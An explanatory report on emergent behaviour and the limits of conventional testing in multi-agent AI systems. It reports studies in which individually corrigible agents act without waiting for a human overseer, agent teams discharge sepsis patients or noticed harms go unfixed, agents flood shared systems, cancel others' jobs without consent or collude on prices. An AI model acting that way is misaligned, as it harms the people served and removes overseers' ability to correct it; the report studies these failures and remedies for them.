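# Emergent behaviour, randomness and connected risk in multi-agent AI systems, and the limits of conventional testing

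## What is a multi-agent AI system, and what do ordinary tests assume about it?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that can affect one another, for example through messages, shared files or a shared budget. Developers build these systems for work that is too long or too varied for one agent, such as a large programming job or a research question with many sources. They are hard to test because they can fail in ways that no test of a single agent reveals, and because the same system can behave differently on two runs from the same starting point.

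An agent here means a large language model with instructions, memory and tools that acts over many steps towards a goal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook definition of an agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that assembles the model's prompts, carries out its tool calls and returns the results to it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the resulting loop, in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. A fixed pipeline that calls a language model at set points has no such loop and follows the steps its programmer laid down, whereas an agent can change course when a step fails. Verbs like "plan" are shorthand, which Reid and colleagues use for output that would count as planning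 if a person produced it, without making any claim about what goes on inside the model.

Reid and colleagues count two agents as a system if one can affect what the other does or knows, even if only through a document that both edit. Two copies of the same agent count as two agents because each works from its own context. Engineers use "run" to mean one complete execution of the whole system from a given starting state, and "trace" to mean the record of that run's messages, tool calls and actions.

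### Arrangements and owners

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much the same team, describes the main ways to arrange agents inside one organisation. In the arrangement that is easiest to picture, an agent or program called the orchestrator divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called delegates, and merges their results. Messages run between the orchestrator and each delegate. The delegates generally do not see the whole task, so if the orchestrator divides it badly, none of them has the information to correct the mistake.

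In a collaborative swarm, agents share one goal, exchange messages often and in all directions, and divide the work among themselves without a central coordinator. For example, a forecasting exercise might put agents assigned to geopolitical, technical and legal questions into one conversation.

Separate agents with ongoing tasks look more like the departments of a firm. An HR agent, a finance agent and an IT agent each have their own job and memory, and they interact only where their jobs overlap. Each agent's goal suits its department but may not suit the firm as a whole.

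In mid-2026, businesses still rarely set up agents to work together. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for their 2026 report, and had not yet seen an organisation intentionally connect agents across several business functions. Coding tools were the exception, since some start worker agents in parallel under an orchestrator. Some customer-service systems pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist one, but often only one agent is active at a time and it receives the full context. Agents can also interact without anyone planning it, through shared calendars, documents and code.

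Who controls the agents also matters. A lamp shop might use three agents for its purchasing. A forecasting agent estimates next month's demand from recent records. A buying agent adds a 10 per cent safety margin, picks a supplier and drafts the order. An approval agent releases any order that is at most 15 per cent larger than the last one and sends anything bigger to a human.

While the shop runs all three agents, it has what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, meaning that one organisation deploys every agent and can inspect or change any of them. If the buying agent trades on a marketplace whose rules bind every member, governance is federated, and the shop controls only its own side of each deal. If the buying agent contacts whatever supplier agents it finds on the web, it works in an open environment, with unknown counterparties and no central authority. The governance arrangement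 also limits what the shop can test, because it can run tests on its own agents but not on a stranger's.

### Emergent behaviour

Suppose the forecasting agent searches the shared folder for recent records and finds the team's own past orders. It treats an order for 100 lamps as demand for 100. The buying agent adds its margin and drafts an order for 110. The approval agent detects a rise of 10 per cent and approves the order. The next order is for 121, and after ten rounds the shop is ordering 259 lamps, though it sells 100 a month. A tester who gave each agent a sample input and checked the reply would have passed all three.

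Emergent behaviour is a pattern in a group that appears when its members interact and that nobody can infer from tests of the members alone. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers also use the term in other senses.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives the strictest version of the modest idea. It considers a system of small parts, a rule for how the parts change from moment to moment, and any conditions that reach the system from outside. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step and observing the result. Bedau's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which a dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only with two or three living neighbours. Five cells in a shape called the R pentomino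 set off long, irregular growth. Nobody knows a shortcut for working out whether that growth ever stops, but running the game shows that the pattern settles down after 1,103 steps.

The definition still applies when a system involves chance. Bedau counts each random event as another outside condition, so the outcome still follows from the parts, the rule and the results of those random events. When agents' replies vary, one run shows only one possible outcome, so it takes many runs to learn what the group tends to do.

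The lamp shop is not an example of weak emergence by Bedau's standard, because a formula, 100 × 1.1ⁿ, gives its orders after *n* rounds without simulating each one. If language models that respond to one another's messages replaced the fixed margins, there would be no known formula, though nobody has proved that none exists. For AI agents, then, weak emergence is best taken as the practical claim that the group outcome follows from the parts and their interactions, and that the only workable way to find it is to run or simulate the system. Bedau leaves room for this looser sense in a footnote, which mentions derivations that exist but take far more steps than any human could grasp.

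Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, gives an even less demanding definition. He calls a fact weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the lower-level rules, so emergence depends partly on the observer. One of his examples, taken from Douglas Hofstadter, is an operating system that overloads at around 35 users, a number that need not appear anywhere in the code.

Strong emergence is the bolder claim that some facts about the whole do not follow from facts about the parts, even in principle. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case, while Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". Nothing about a team of agents requires it. According to *What is emergence, after all?* (2025), scientists who speak of emergence almost always mean the weak kind.

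Emergence in a multi-agent system is different from the "emergent abilities" of a single language model, which are skills that appear after training and that its developers could not have predicted. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) applies Bedau's notion of emergence to a single model by treating its artificial neurons as the parts, whereas the parts of a multi-agent system are whole agents. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a social pattern in a group of agents may come from their interaction, or may be something each model picked up from human-written training data.

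### The conventional tests

Conventional testing checks components, alone and combined, against a fixed set of inputs with expected outputs. A unit test checks one component, using simple stand-ins for everything it would otherwise contact. For example, the tester gives the forecasting agent a file with sales of 100 lamps in each of six months and expects a forecast of about 100. An integration test connects components and checks what passes between them, for example that a forecast of 120 lamps reaches the buying agent as 120 lamps, not 120 boxes.

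A regression test repeats earlier checks after a change, such as a new prompt or model version, to find out whether anything got worse. An end-to-end test runs the complete flow, from the sales file to the order in the supplier's system, and can include side effects such as new database entries. An end-to-end test needs a setting close to the deployed one. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that without such a setting, it is difficult to say where integration testing stops and end-to-end testing begins.

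Each of these tests needs a test oracle, the rule that decides whether an output is correct. The oracle for the size of the lamp order is arithmetic, but choosing a supplier takes judgement, and several answers may be fine. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) explains that an oracle can reject valid behaviour or miss a defect. If the shop's oracle accepts only the cheapest supplier, it will reject a sensible order from one that is slightly more expensive and much faster. If it checks only the quantity, it will pass an order that goes to the wrong address.

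### What a passing suite takes for granted

If all the tests pass, the shop knows that its agents handled those inputs on that occasion. To conclude that the system is fit to use, the tester must also assume five things, usually without writing them down.

1. The same input gives the same output. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, writes the conventional test as an equality, f(x) = y, which a single run can settle. If yesterday's sales file led to an order for 110 lamps, today's run on the same file must do so too, and any difference means that somebody changed something. Language models usually pick their words by a weighted random draw, so agents strain this assumption from the start.

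2. Sound parts make a sound whole. This is true of a compositional property, one that a system has whenever each of its parts has it. If every agent writes only in English, the team's whole log is in English. Safety may not work like that, and Reid and colleagues warned in 2025 that a collection of safe agents "does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

3. Failures are independent of one another, and so are test runs. Say the forecasting agent gets one case in 20 wrong and the approval agent, in separate tests, also gets one case in 20 wrong. They fail together in one case in 400 (1/20 × 1/20) if the two slips have nothing to do with each other. If the same cases trip up both, they fail together in one case in 20. As for test runs, a hundred of them amount to a hundred pieces of evidence only if no run leaves something behind, such as a saved file, that shapes the next.

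4. The chosen cases cover what matters. No suite tries every input, so testers pick a sample and measure how much of the system it exercises, often by the share of the program's statements or branches that ran. With agents it is less clear what to count. The code of an ordinary program spells out what the program can do, whereas an agent's range of behaviour, as *FLARE* (2026) puts it, follows only implicitly from its prompt and tools. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for when a suite of agent tests is large enough.

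5. The tested system and its setting resemble the deployed ones. The degree to which a test result holds in the setting of actual use is its external validity. Bhardwaj gives an illustration: an agent routes 93 per cent of support tickets correctly on Monday, the provider silently updates the underlying model, and by Wednesday the figure is 71 per cent. Monday's result was accurate, but about a system that no longer existed.

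*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers, lists similar assumptions about repeatability, decomposition into parts, the operating setting and change over time. It adds that goals such as "escalate appropriately" are hard to specify exactly, which is a problem for the oracle. The list has no separate entry for independence, which is easy to overlook because it is not a feature of any one component. Independence is assumed only when someone multiplies two failure rates or adds up the results of several runs.

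Engineers who run large distributed systems, in which programs on many machines depend on one another, have long known that such assumptions are imperfect. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, described unwanted emergent behaviour in ordinary software years before anyone built agents on language models. Rosenthal (2017), a Netflix engineer, argued in the talk *Principles of Chaos Engineering* that distributed systems create threats that classical testing does not address. A manifesto with the same title warns that services can interact with unpredictable results even when each works properly, and that systems behave differently depending on their environment and traffic. As Mirto and colleagues acknowledge, careful testers never assumed that sound functions automatically make a sound system; integration tests exist for that reason.

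Even ordinary software tests were never completely repeatable. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when the code hasn't changed, and Bhardwaj cites research that attributes 2 to 16 per cent of test failures in large software projects to flakiness. Programmers usually treat a flaky test as a defect and get rid of it. Bhardwaj argues that with agents, the variation is part of the system being tested, and the test has to allow for it.

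## Does safe behaviour carry over from one agent to a team?

Safe behaviour carries over to a team for some properties but not for others. Suppose the lamp shop has grown and now runs ten buying agents on a total budget of $5,000 a week. It limits each agent to $1,000, and every agent obeys. "No agent spends more than $1,000" is a compositional property, because it holds for the team whenever it holds for each member. "The team spends no more than $5,000" is not compositional, because the team can overspend even when every agent stays within its limit. If each agent spends $600, the team spends $6,000, and at worst it spends $10,000.

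The shop could lower each agent's limit to $500, so that all ten together could spend no more than $5,000. But then an agent with a good reason to spend $800 could not do so, even in a week when the others bought nothing. The shop could instead keep a running total of the team's spending and block any order that would take it past $5,000. Testing one buying agent would not show whether this check works, because it depends on what the whole team spends.

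In this example, no agent behaves differently because of the others. The harder cases are those where an agent is safe alone but acts differently in a group.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it allows humans to oversee it, correct it and switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved that individually corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible.

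Their model extends a game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017 for one agent and one human. The agent can take an action but does not know the action's value to the human, *u*. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or wait and let the human decide. The human knows *u* but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means more mistakes. The agent counts as corrigible if the expected value of waiting is at least as high as that of acting at once or switching off.

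Waiting is attractive to an unsure agent because the human will probably block a harmful action. It is less attractive to a confident agent with an error-prone overseer. If the agent's belief about *u* is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is corrigible exactly when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. If σ and β are both 1, the cut-offs are −0.5 and 0.5.

For a group, Agrawal and colleagues use the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no agent would want to change on its own. A group is corrigible if "everyone waits" is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent likes waiting at least as much as its other options. (They consider only equilibria in which agents do not choose at random.)

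In the main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects a value of 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other one. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second.

If agent 2 switches off, agent 1's expected value is 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. Agent 2 does the same when agent 1 is off. Each agent is therefore individually corrigible, which the paper defines as being corrigible when all other agents are off.

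If agent 2 launches its campaign, however, agent 1 expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from waiting. Waiting is worse because the manager might then run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to do harm. So agent 1 launches without asking. Agent 1 also does better by launching if agent 2 waits, since it then expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting. The only equilibrium is for both to launch, where agent 1 expects −0.10 and agent 2 expects 0.10. Each would have expected about 0.4 if both had waited.

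This failure cannot occur if the two campaigns together are worth exactly the sum of their separate values. Agent 2's campaign then adds the same amount whatever agent 1 does, so it does not affect how agent 1 compares its options. The proof works for any number of agents, but a small deviation from the exact sum can break it. Suppose running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects 0.40 from its own campaign now compares its options as if it expected 0.55, which is above the cut-off of 0.5.

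The failure theorem shows only that such cases exist, and its model is simple. Two agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, and hold fixed beliefs known to both. One human oversees both agents and sometimes errs. If the agents knew all the values and the human never erred, waiting would never be worse than the alternatives. The advertising agents are also barely corrigible to begin with, at 0.49 against 0.48. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave an example with a wider margin. Two countries' cyber-defence agents each prefer waiting by 5 to 4 when alone, but together they can settle on either both waiting or both acting.

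Language models do not choose by calculating expected values like this, so we cannot use the proof to estimate how often real teams go wrong. Developers have published little evidence about this. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson found almost no tests of several agents together in system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models.

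### The same model as one agent and as a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. Ten of the 12 tasks were requests to a consulting firm, modelled on cases where US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of minorities, who refinance frequently and pay late fees.

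The consulting teams had managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another, plus a communications director who wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the roles and had to simulate the discussion before writing. In the other two tasks, a software team built a news recommender and a treatment policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A project manager split the work, and coders needed other coders to approve their code.

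Shen and colleagues scored the software by running it on unseen data. They had LLM judges (language models that grade other models' output) rate the proposals for business value and ethics from 1 to 7. The ethics criteria came from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, so the ethics score measures only whether a Claude model still follows its developer's rules when it works in a team.

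With Claude Opus 4.1, safe behaviour often did not carry over from single agents to teams. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the consulting teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics. The ethics gaps were smaller on the two software tasks, at 0.14 for the recommender and 0.15 for sepsis.

Refusals explain some of the consulting gap. Single agents refused more requests than teams did, and a refusal gets full or nearly full marks for ethics. When an agent in a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and finished the proposal without it. When Shen and colleagues left out all refusals, the gap on the seven-point scale shrank only from 2.92 to 2.27 points.

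LLM judges might also reward cautious wording. To check, the researchers asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. The crowdworkers did not know whether a team or a single agent had written each proposal. They gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72, while the LLM judges gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85. Only one person rated each proposal, so agreement between raters can't be measured, but the difference is large and in the same direction as the LLM judges found.

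The choice of model mattered more than how the consulting team was organised, which made little difference across 90 randomly drawn teams of 3 to 16 agents. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell to 0.045 on the consulting tasks and 0.007 on sepsis. On the recommender, Opus 4.5 was more careful than Opus 4.1 by the same amount alone and in a team, so the gap did not change. The two GPT models showed no general gap, but this is only weakly reassuring because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even alone, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format.

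One pair of runs on the recommender shows how dividing up the work can defeat its purpose. The team's documentation listed minimising misinformation as a goal, but the ranking code, written by a different agent, put the articles with the highest misinformation scores at the top. Of the 50 articles the team's program recommended, 88 per cent were misinformation, compared with 20 per cent for the single agent. This looks more like a botched handover than a decision to trade accuracy for clicks. Anyone who had run the finished program and looked at the list could have spotted the error.

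### The sepsis experiment

Some of the same researchers then studied why such gaps arise. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured the single-vs-team gap, the difference in a safety score between one agent and a team built on the same model and given the same task. They tested five Claude models and repeated each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

The main task was to write a program that reads intensive-care patients' records and decides whether to treat or discharge each patient. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case of sepsis is fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average.

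No program can meet both goals, so the experiment measures which one a program prioritises. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and the safety goal requires treating at least 27 of the 28. A perfect program that treated those 27 and nobody else would spend $1,445 per patient. The business goal leaves enough money to treat only 14 people, at most half of the sepsis cases.

The single agent wrote the whole program. In the team, a project manager (the orchestrator, in the terms used earlier) split the job into eight parts, one for each coder. All nine agents shared a folder, but the coders could not message one another. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis patients that the finished program selected for treatment.

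With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams scored about 59 percentage points lower than single agents. In a test set with 28 sepsis patients, that means 16 or 17 more people discharged without treatment. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The results for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 do not support the hope that newer models were closing the gap on this task, which Shen and colleagues' earlier results with Opus 4.5 might have raised. The two studies organised their teams differently, however, so they are not strictly comparable.

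The gap does not simply grow with capability either. Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents build a news recommender that had to pick 50 articles from a pool of 90, half of which was misinformation. The safety goal was at most 5 per cent misinformation, and the business goal was 5 million views. Misinformation tended to attract more views, so the goals again conflicted. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a Mythos Preview team only on the recommender would not have revealed its 59-point gap on the sepsis task.

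On the ten consulting tasks, the researchers compared a single consultant with a flat team of eleven and a hierarchical team of twelve. The gap between the single agent and the teams was clear for Opus 4.1, present in some conditions for Opus 4.7, and smaller for the other models. Some comparisons rest on incomplete data. In the worst case, 124 of 150 single-agent runs with Sonnet 4.6 dropped out, including those that never produced a proposal. If many of those runs were refusals, the remaining ones make the single agent look less cautious than it was.

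### Who checks the finished program?

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else when several could deal with it. Psychologists have studied it in bystanders to emergencies since the 1960s. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses the term in a formal sense, for cases where more than one agent is responsible for an outcome, as when two factories both pollute a river and the fish would have survived if either had not. Srinivasan and colleagues instead measured behaviour, testing whether agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team.

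Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of every run and checked whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, whether any agent saw that the program was missing sepsis patients, and, if so, whether any agent tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams tested less often than single agents, found the harm less often, and were less likely to attempt a repair once they had found it. Some agents argued that the harm did not need fixing or that another agent should fix it. Others noticed the harm and carried on without comment.

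The next step was a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some step in between. Across all five models, single agents scored on average 24.1 points higher than teams. A regression then estimated how much of that advantage remains between runs that are alike in these behaviours:

| Runs compared are alike in | Remaining advantage of the single agent |
|---|---|
| model only | 24.1 points |
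| model and testing | 18.4 points |
| model, testing and discovering harm | 16.8 points |
| model, testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix | 3.9 points |

The three behaviours together account for 20.2 of the 24.1 points, or 84 per cent. Most of the drop comes from adding attempted fixes to the comparison. Other things equal, runs in which an agent discovered the harm but nobody tried to repair it scored lower than runs in which nobody discovered it.

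Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the set-ups at random, so the total difference between teams and single agents is causal. However, they only observed which runs included testing, discovery or fixing, so the study does not establish that missing checks caused 84 per cent of the gap. If a project manager happened to write especially careful instructions, for example, its coders might test more and also write a more cautious program. The regression would then attribute some of that caution to the testing.

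The labels may also be unreliable. Sonnet 4.6 received each run's final score before the transcripts, to show what harm looked like in that run. It had to support every positive answer with a quotation, which limits invention, but the score could still have influenced which evidence it picked out.

The share also varies by model. It is 56 per cent for Opus 4.7, 79 per cent for Mythos Preview and 84 per cent for Opus 4.1. For Opus 4.6 it exceeds 100 per cent, which means that after the adjustment the teams did slightly better than the single agents.

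On the recommender task, the same three behaviours account for only 16 per cent of the gap, and even that could be due to chance. Agents in ordinary teams rarely discovered harm on this task, doing so in about 7 per cent of runs, compared with 27 per cent on the sepsis task. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good candidate for explaining most of the sepsis gap, but something else must explain most of the recommender gap.

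### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether letting agents talk or check one another's work would help when nobody takes charge of the finished program. They tried a group chat and three kinds of review: a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and the project manager reviewing everything. They then repeated the reviews with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap. Similarly, Shen and colleagues had found that reviewers in their software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

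It also didn't work to tell all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole, or to make them report concerns to the project manager.

Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file, including other coders' work. A separate remedy was a safety specification, which the project manager wrote before dividing up the task and shared with every coder. The table gives the sepsis results as points gained over the ordinary team.

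| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety specification | Team with safety lead | Team with specification and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 54 | 54 | 79 | 84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 16 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | −3 | 7 | 38 | 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 19 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 6 | 11 | −1 | 11 |

Combining the specification with a lead was the only remedy that reliably brought teams into the range of single agents, some of which had also received a safety reminder. It worked in the worst tenth of runs as well as on average. The group chat seemed to work very well for Mythos Preview but not to help Opus 4.6, which is a good reason not to judge a remedy on one model.

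In the Mythos row, the ordinary team must have started at 16 per cent or less, because the gain was 84 points and no score can exceed 100 per cent. By the same reasoning, the single agent averaged at most about 75 per cent, well short of the 95 per cent goal. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent as their target because it represents a well-informed decision-maker who weighs the whole problem. The single agent was still a compromise, and a well-structured team was safer on this task.

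The lead and the specification seem to help in different ways. Testing, discovering harm and attempting fixes account for 76 per cent of the lead's benefit on sepsis but only 6 per cent of the specification's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made coders more cautious within their own parts, without making anyone more likely to check the whole. The earlier warning about cause also applies here.

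On the recommender, the combination brought teams to within a few points of the single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. Adding only the lead raised team scores by just 1.5 points on average. In the consulting task with Opus 4.1, the equivalent was an ethics lead that was outside the normal chain of delegation and had authority over the team. Teams with that lead scored higher on ethics than the single agent.

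Other kinds of team may need something different. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user, and measured the group's performance, not its safety. A lead helped when the agents shared a computing budget. When they queued for a software release, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the order of priority.

### How far the results reach

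In both studies, the software tasks and most of the consulting tasks were built so that the safer choice works against the client's business goal. A team with a low safety score has usually done better on that goal, and the score does not show that the team was careless in general. Neither study shows whether teams are less safe than single agents when the safer choice barely affects the business goal. Conflicts between cost and caution are common in real work, but few real instructions set two numerical targets that cannot both be met.

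The behaviour behind the sepsis gap isn't always a fault. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and a coder that stays within its assigned part is doing what most people would want. An agent that rewrites other agents' files whenever it disapproves of them would also be a hazard. The safety lead addresses this by giving one agent explicit permission.

All five models in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues belong to Anthropic's Claude family, and the two studies share several researchers and both software datasets, so they do not independently confirm each other. The small gaps rule out the claim that a team is always much less safe than its members, but not the weaker claim that an operator cannot predict a team's behaviour from a single agent's score.

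Some evidence suggests that group effects occur in other model families. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT families. Each model responded first alone and then in groups of two or three copies that discussed each case for up to six rounds. In dilemmas about harming someone directly to save others, such as pushing one person to save five, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable in a group, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. When the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch, the ratings did not change significantly.

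The agents were rating stories, and an agent that calls a harmful act acceptable in a discussion may not carry it out. The task was not divided among them, so each agent saw the whole dilemma. They were copies with the same training, and their judgement still shifted when they talked it over.

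## How does interaction produce behaviour that no agent shows alone?

The agents that discussed moral dilemmas influenced one another only through talk. Agents at work also change one another's surroundings, because they spend from the same budget, edit the same files and react to one another's prices.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies the resulting failures by what the agents want and whether they are meant to cooperate. Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to reach it together. Conflict means that agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Examples include wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of a lake. Collusion means that agents cooperate when they should compete, as when sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense.

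A driving simulation illustrates miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Both had the goal of letting the ambulance through. Pairs without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, and pairs with it failed in 31 of 40. A tester who checked each driver against its own country's rule would have passed both.

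Agents that share a goal can often solve such a problem by talking. One announces its plan, and none has a reason to lie or depart from the plan. Talking is less reliable when goals differ, because an agent may gain by withholding what it knows. Talking can also make collusion easier.

### Feedback between agents

A feedback loop arises when a system's output comes back as part of its input. The lamp shop's growing orders came from a loop inside one firm, but loops also form between unrelated parties. Hammond and colleagues recall that in 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both priced a biology textbook at $24 million.

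Ordinary rules can produce runaway behaviour when they interact. Suppose one pricing program always charges 1 per cent less than its rival, and the other always charges 25 per cent more, perhaps because its owner has better reviews. Tested against a rival with a fixed price of $100, the first would charge $99 and the second $125. Against each other, they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, in every round. A book that starts at $100 costs more than $1 million after 44 rounds.

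These two rules never change. Agents that learn from experience add a difficulty, because each agent's surroundings include other agents that are also changing. In Q-learning, a standard method, a program estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will bring. A program learning alone this way will find the best strategy under fairly mild conditions. When several programs with partly different goals learn together, they can cycle through strategies without ever settling, so the guarantee for one learner does not extend to the group.

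Speed makes feedback loops more dangerous. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, too quickly for people to react and stop it. During the crash, automated traders bought and sold at almost eight times the previous day's volume. Later research concluded that the trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it.

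### Competition for a shared resource

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows how agents can exhaust a resource without any of them aiming to. Claude agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and could not communicate with one another. They soon flooded the system with automated requests, 30 times a second, to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

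An agent gets the next free slot sooner if it alone sends frequent requests. When every agent does so, no agent has an advantage and the requests clog the system. The figures come from one run, and Anthropic does not report how many jobs would have gone through if the agents had taken turns, so the size of the loss is unknown.

A jam like this needs many agents to react in the same way, and copies of one model often do. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their code branch the same name. When a group had to build "something impressive", over half its members chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. They ran into similar problems even though they could have warned one another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the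 others but all lose if everyone does, the agents all betrayed one another at the same moment. Similar choices also make agents more likely to fail together. Anthropic expects more variety among agents with different models and histories.

Agents can also run down a shared resource when they can talk to each other. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which groups of agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. Those models are now old, but newer ones still have trouble sharing.

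Paliskara and colleagues compared two ways of serving several people who need the same resource. Either one agent, which they call the coordinator, handled everyone's requests, or each person had their own agent. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four settings. They chose requests that a current model could easily handle one at a time, so that low scores would point to poor coordination.

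In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers wanted their code merged before a release, but there was not enough time to test it all. In the third, a clinic was fully booked, so an urgent patient could get an appointment only if an agent moved a routine patient. The table gives scores for teams whose agents could message one another. The first two rows show the value of the work completed, as a percentage of the best possible result. The clinic row shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

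| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged a shared meal, booking or trip, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met that request about twice as often as the team did.

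On the computing budget, agents that could not exchange messages did far worse, at 7 per cent for Opus 5 and 2 per cent for Sonnet 5. Even with messages, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16. Larger teams scored lower, especially when they spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished. This waste is conflict in Hammond and colleagues' broad sense, because another agent could have used that part of the budget without leaving anyone worse off.

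The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank others' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A test that measured only the group's total score would therefore favour agents that cancel others' work.

The coordinator has a built-in advantage because it reads every request and can rank them all. It often isn't a realistic alternative, since rival firms or strangers are unlikely to let the same agent act for them. The comparison therefore measures how much separate agents lose through poor coordination, not whether one agent should serve everybody.

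### High prices without an agreement

Two lamp shops each have an agent that sets the price once a week, at either $20 or $25. A lamp costs each shop $10. The first shop's weekly sales are 40 − 2p₁ + p₂, where p₁ is its own price and p₂ is its rival's, and the second shop's sales follow the same rule with the prices swapped. The numbers are invented, but the form of the model, including the choice between two prices, comes from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the first shop's weekly profit.

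| | Rival charges $20 | Rival charges $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges $20 | $200 | $250 |
| Shop charges $25 | $150 | $225 |

If the shops competed for only one week, each agent would choose $20, because that price earns more whatever the rival charges. Each shop would make $200, although each would have made $225 if both had charged the higher price.

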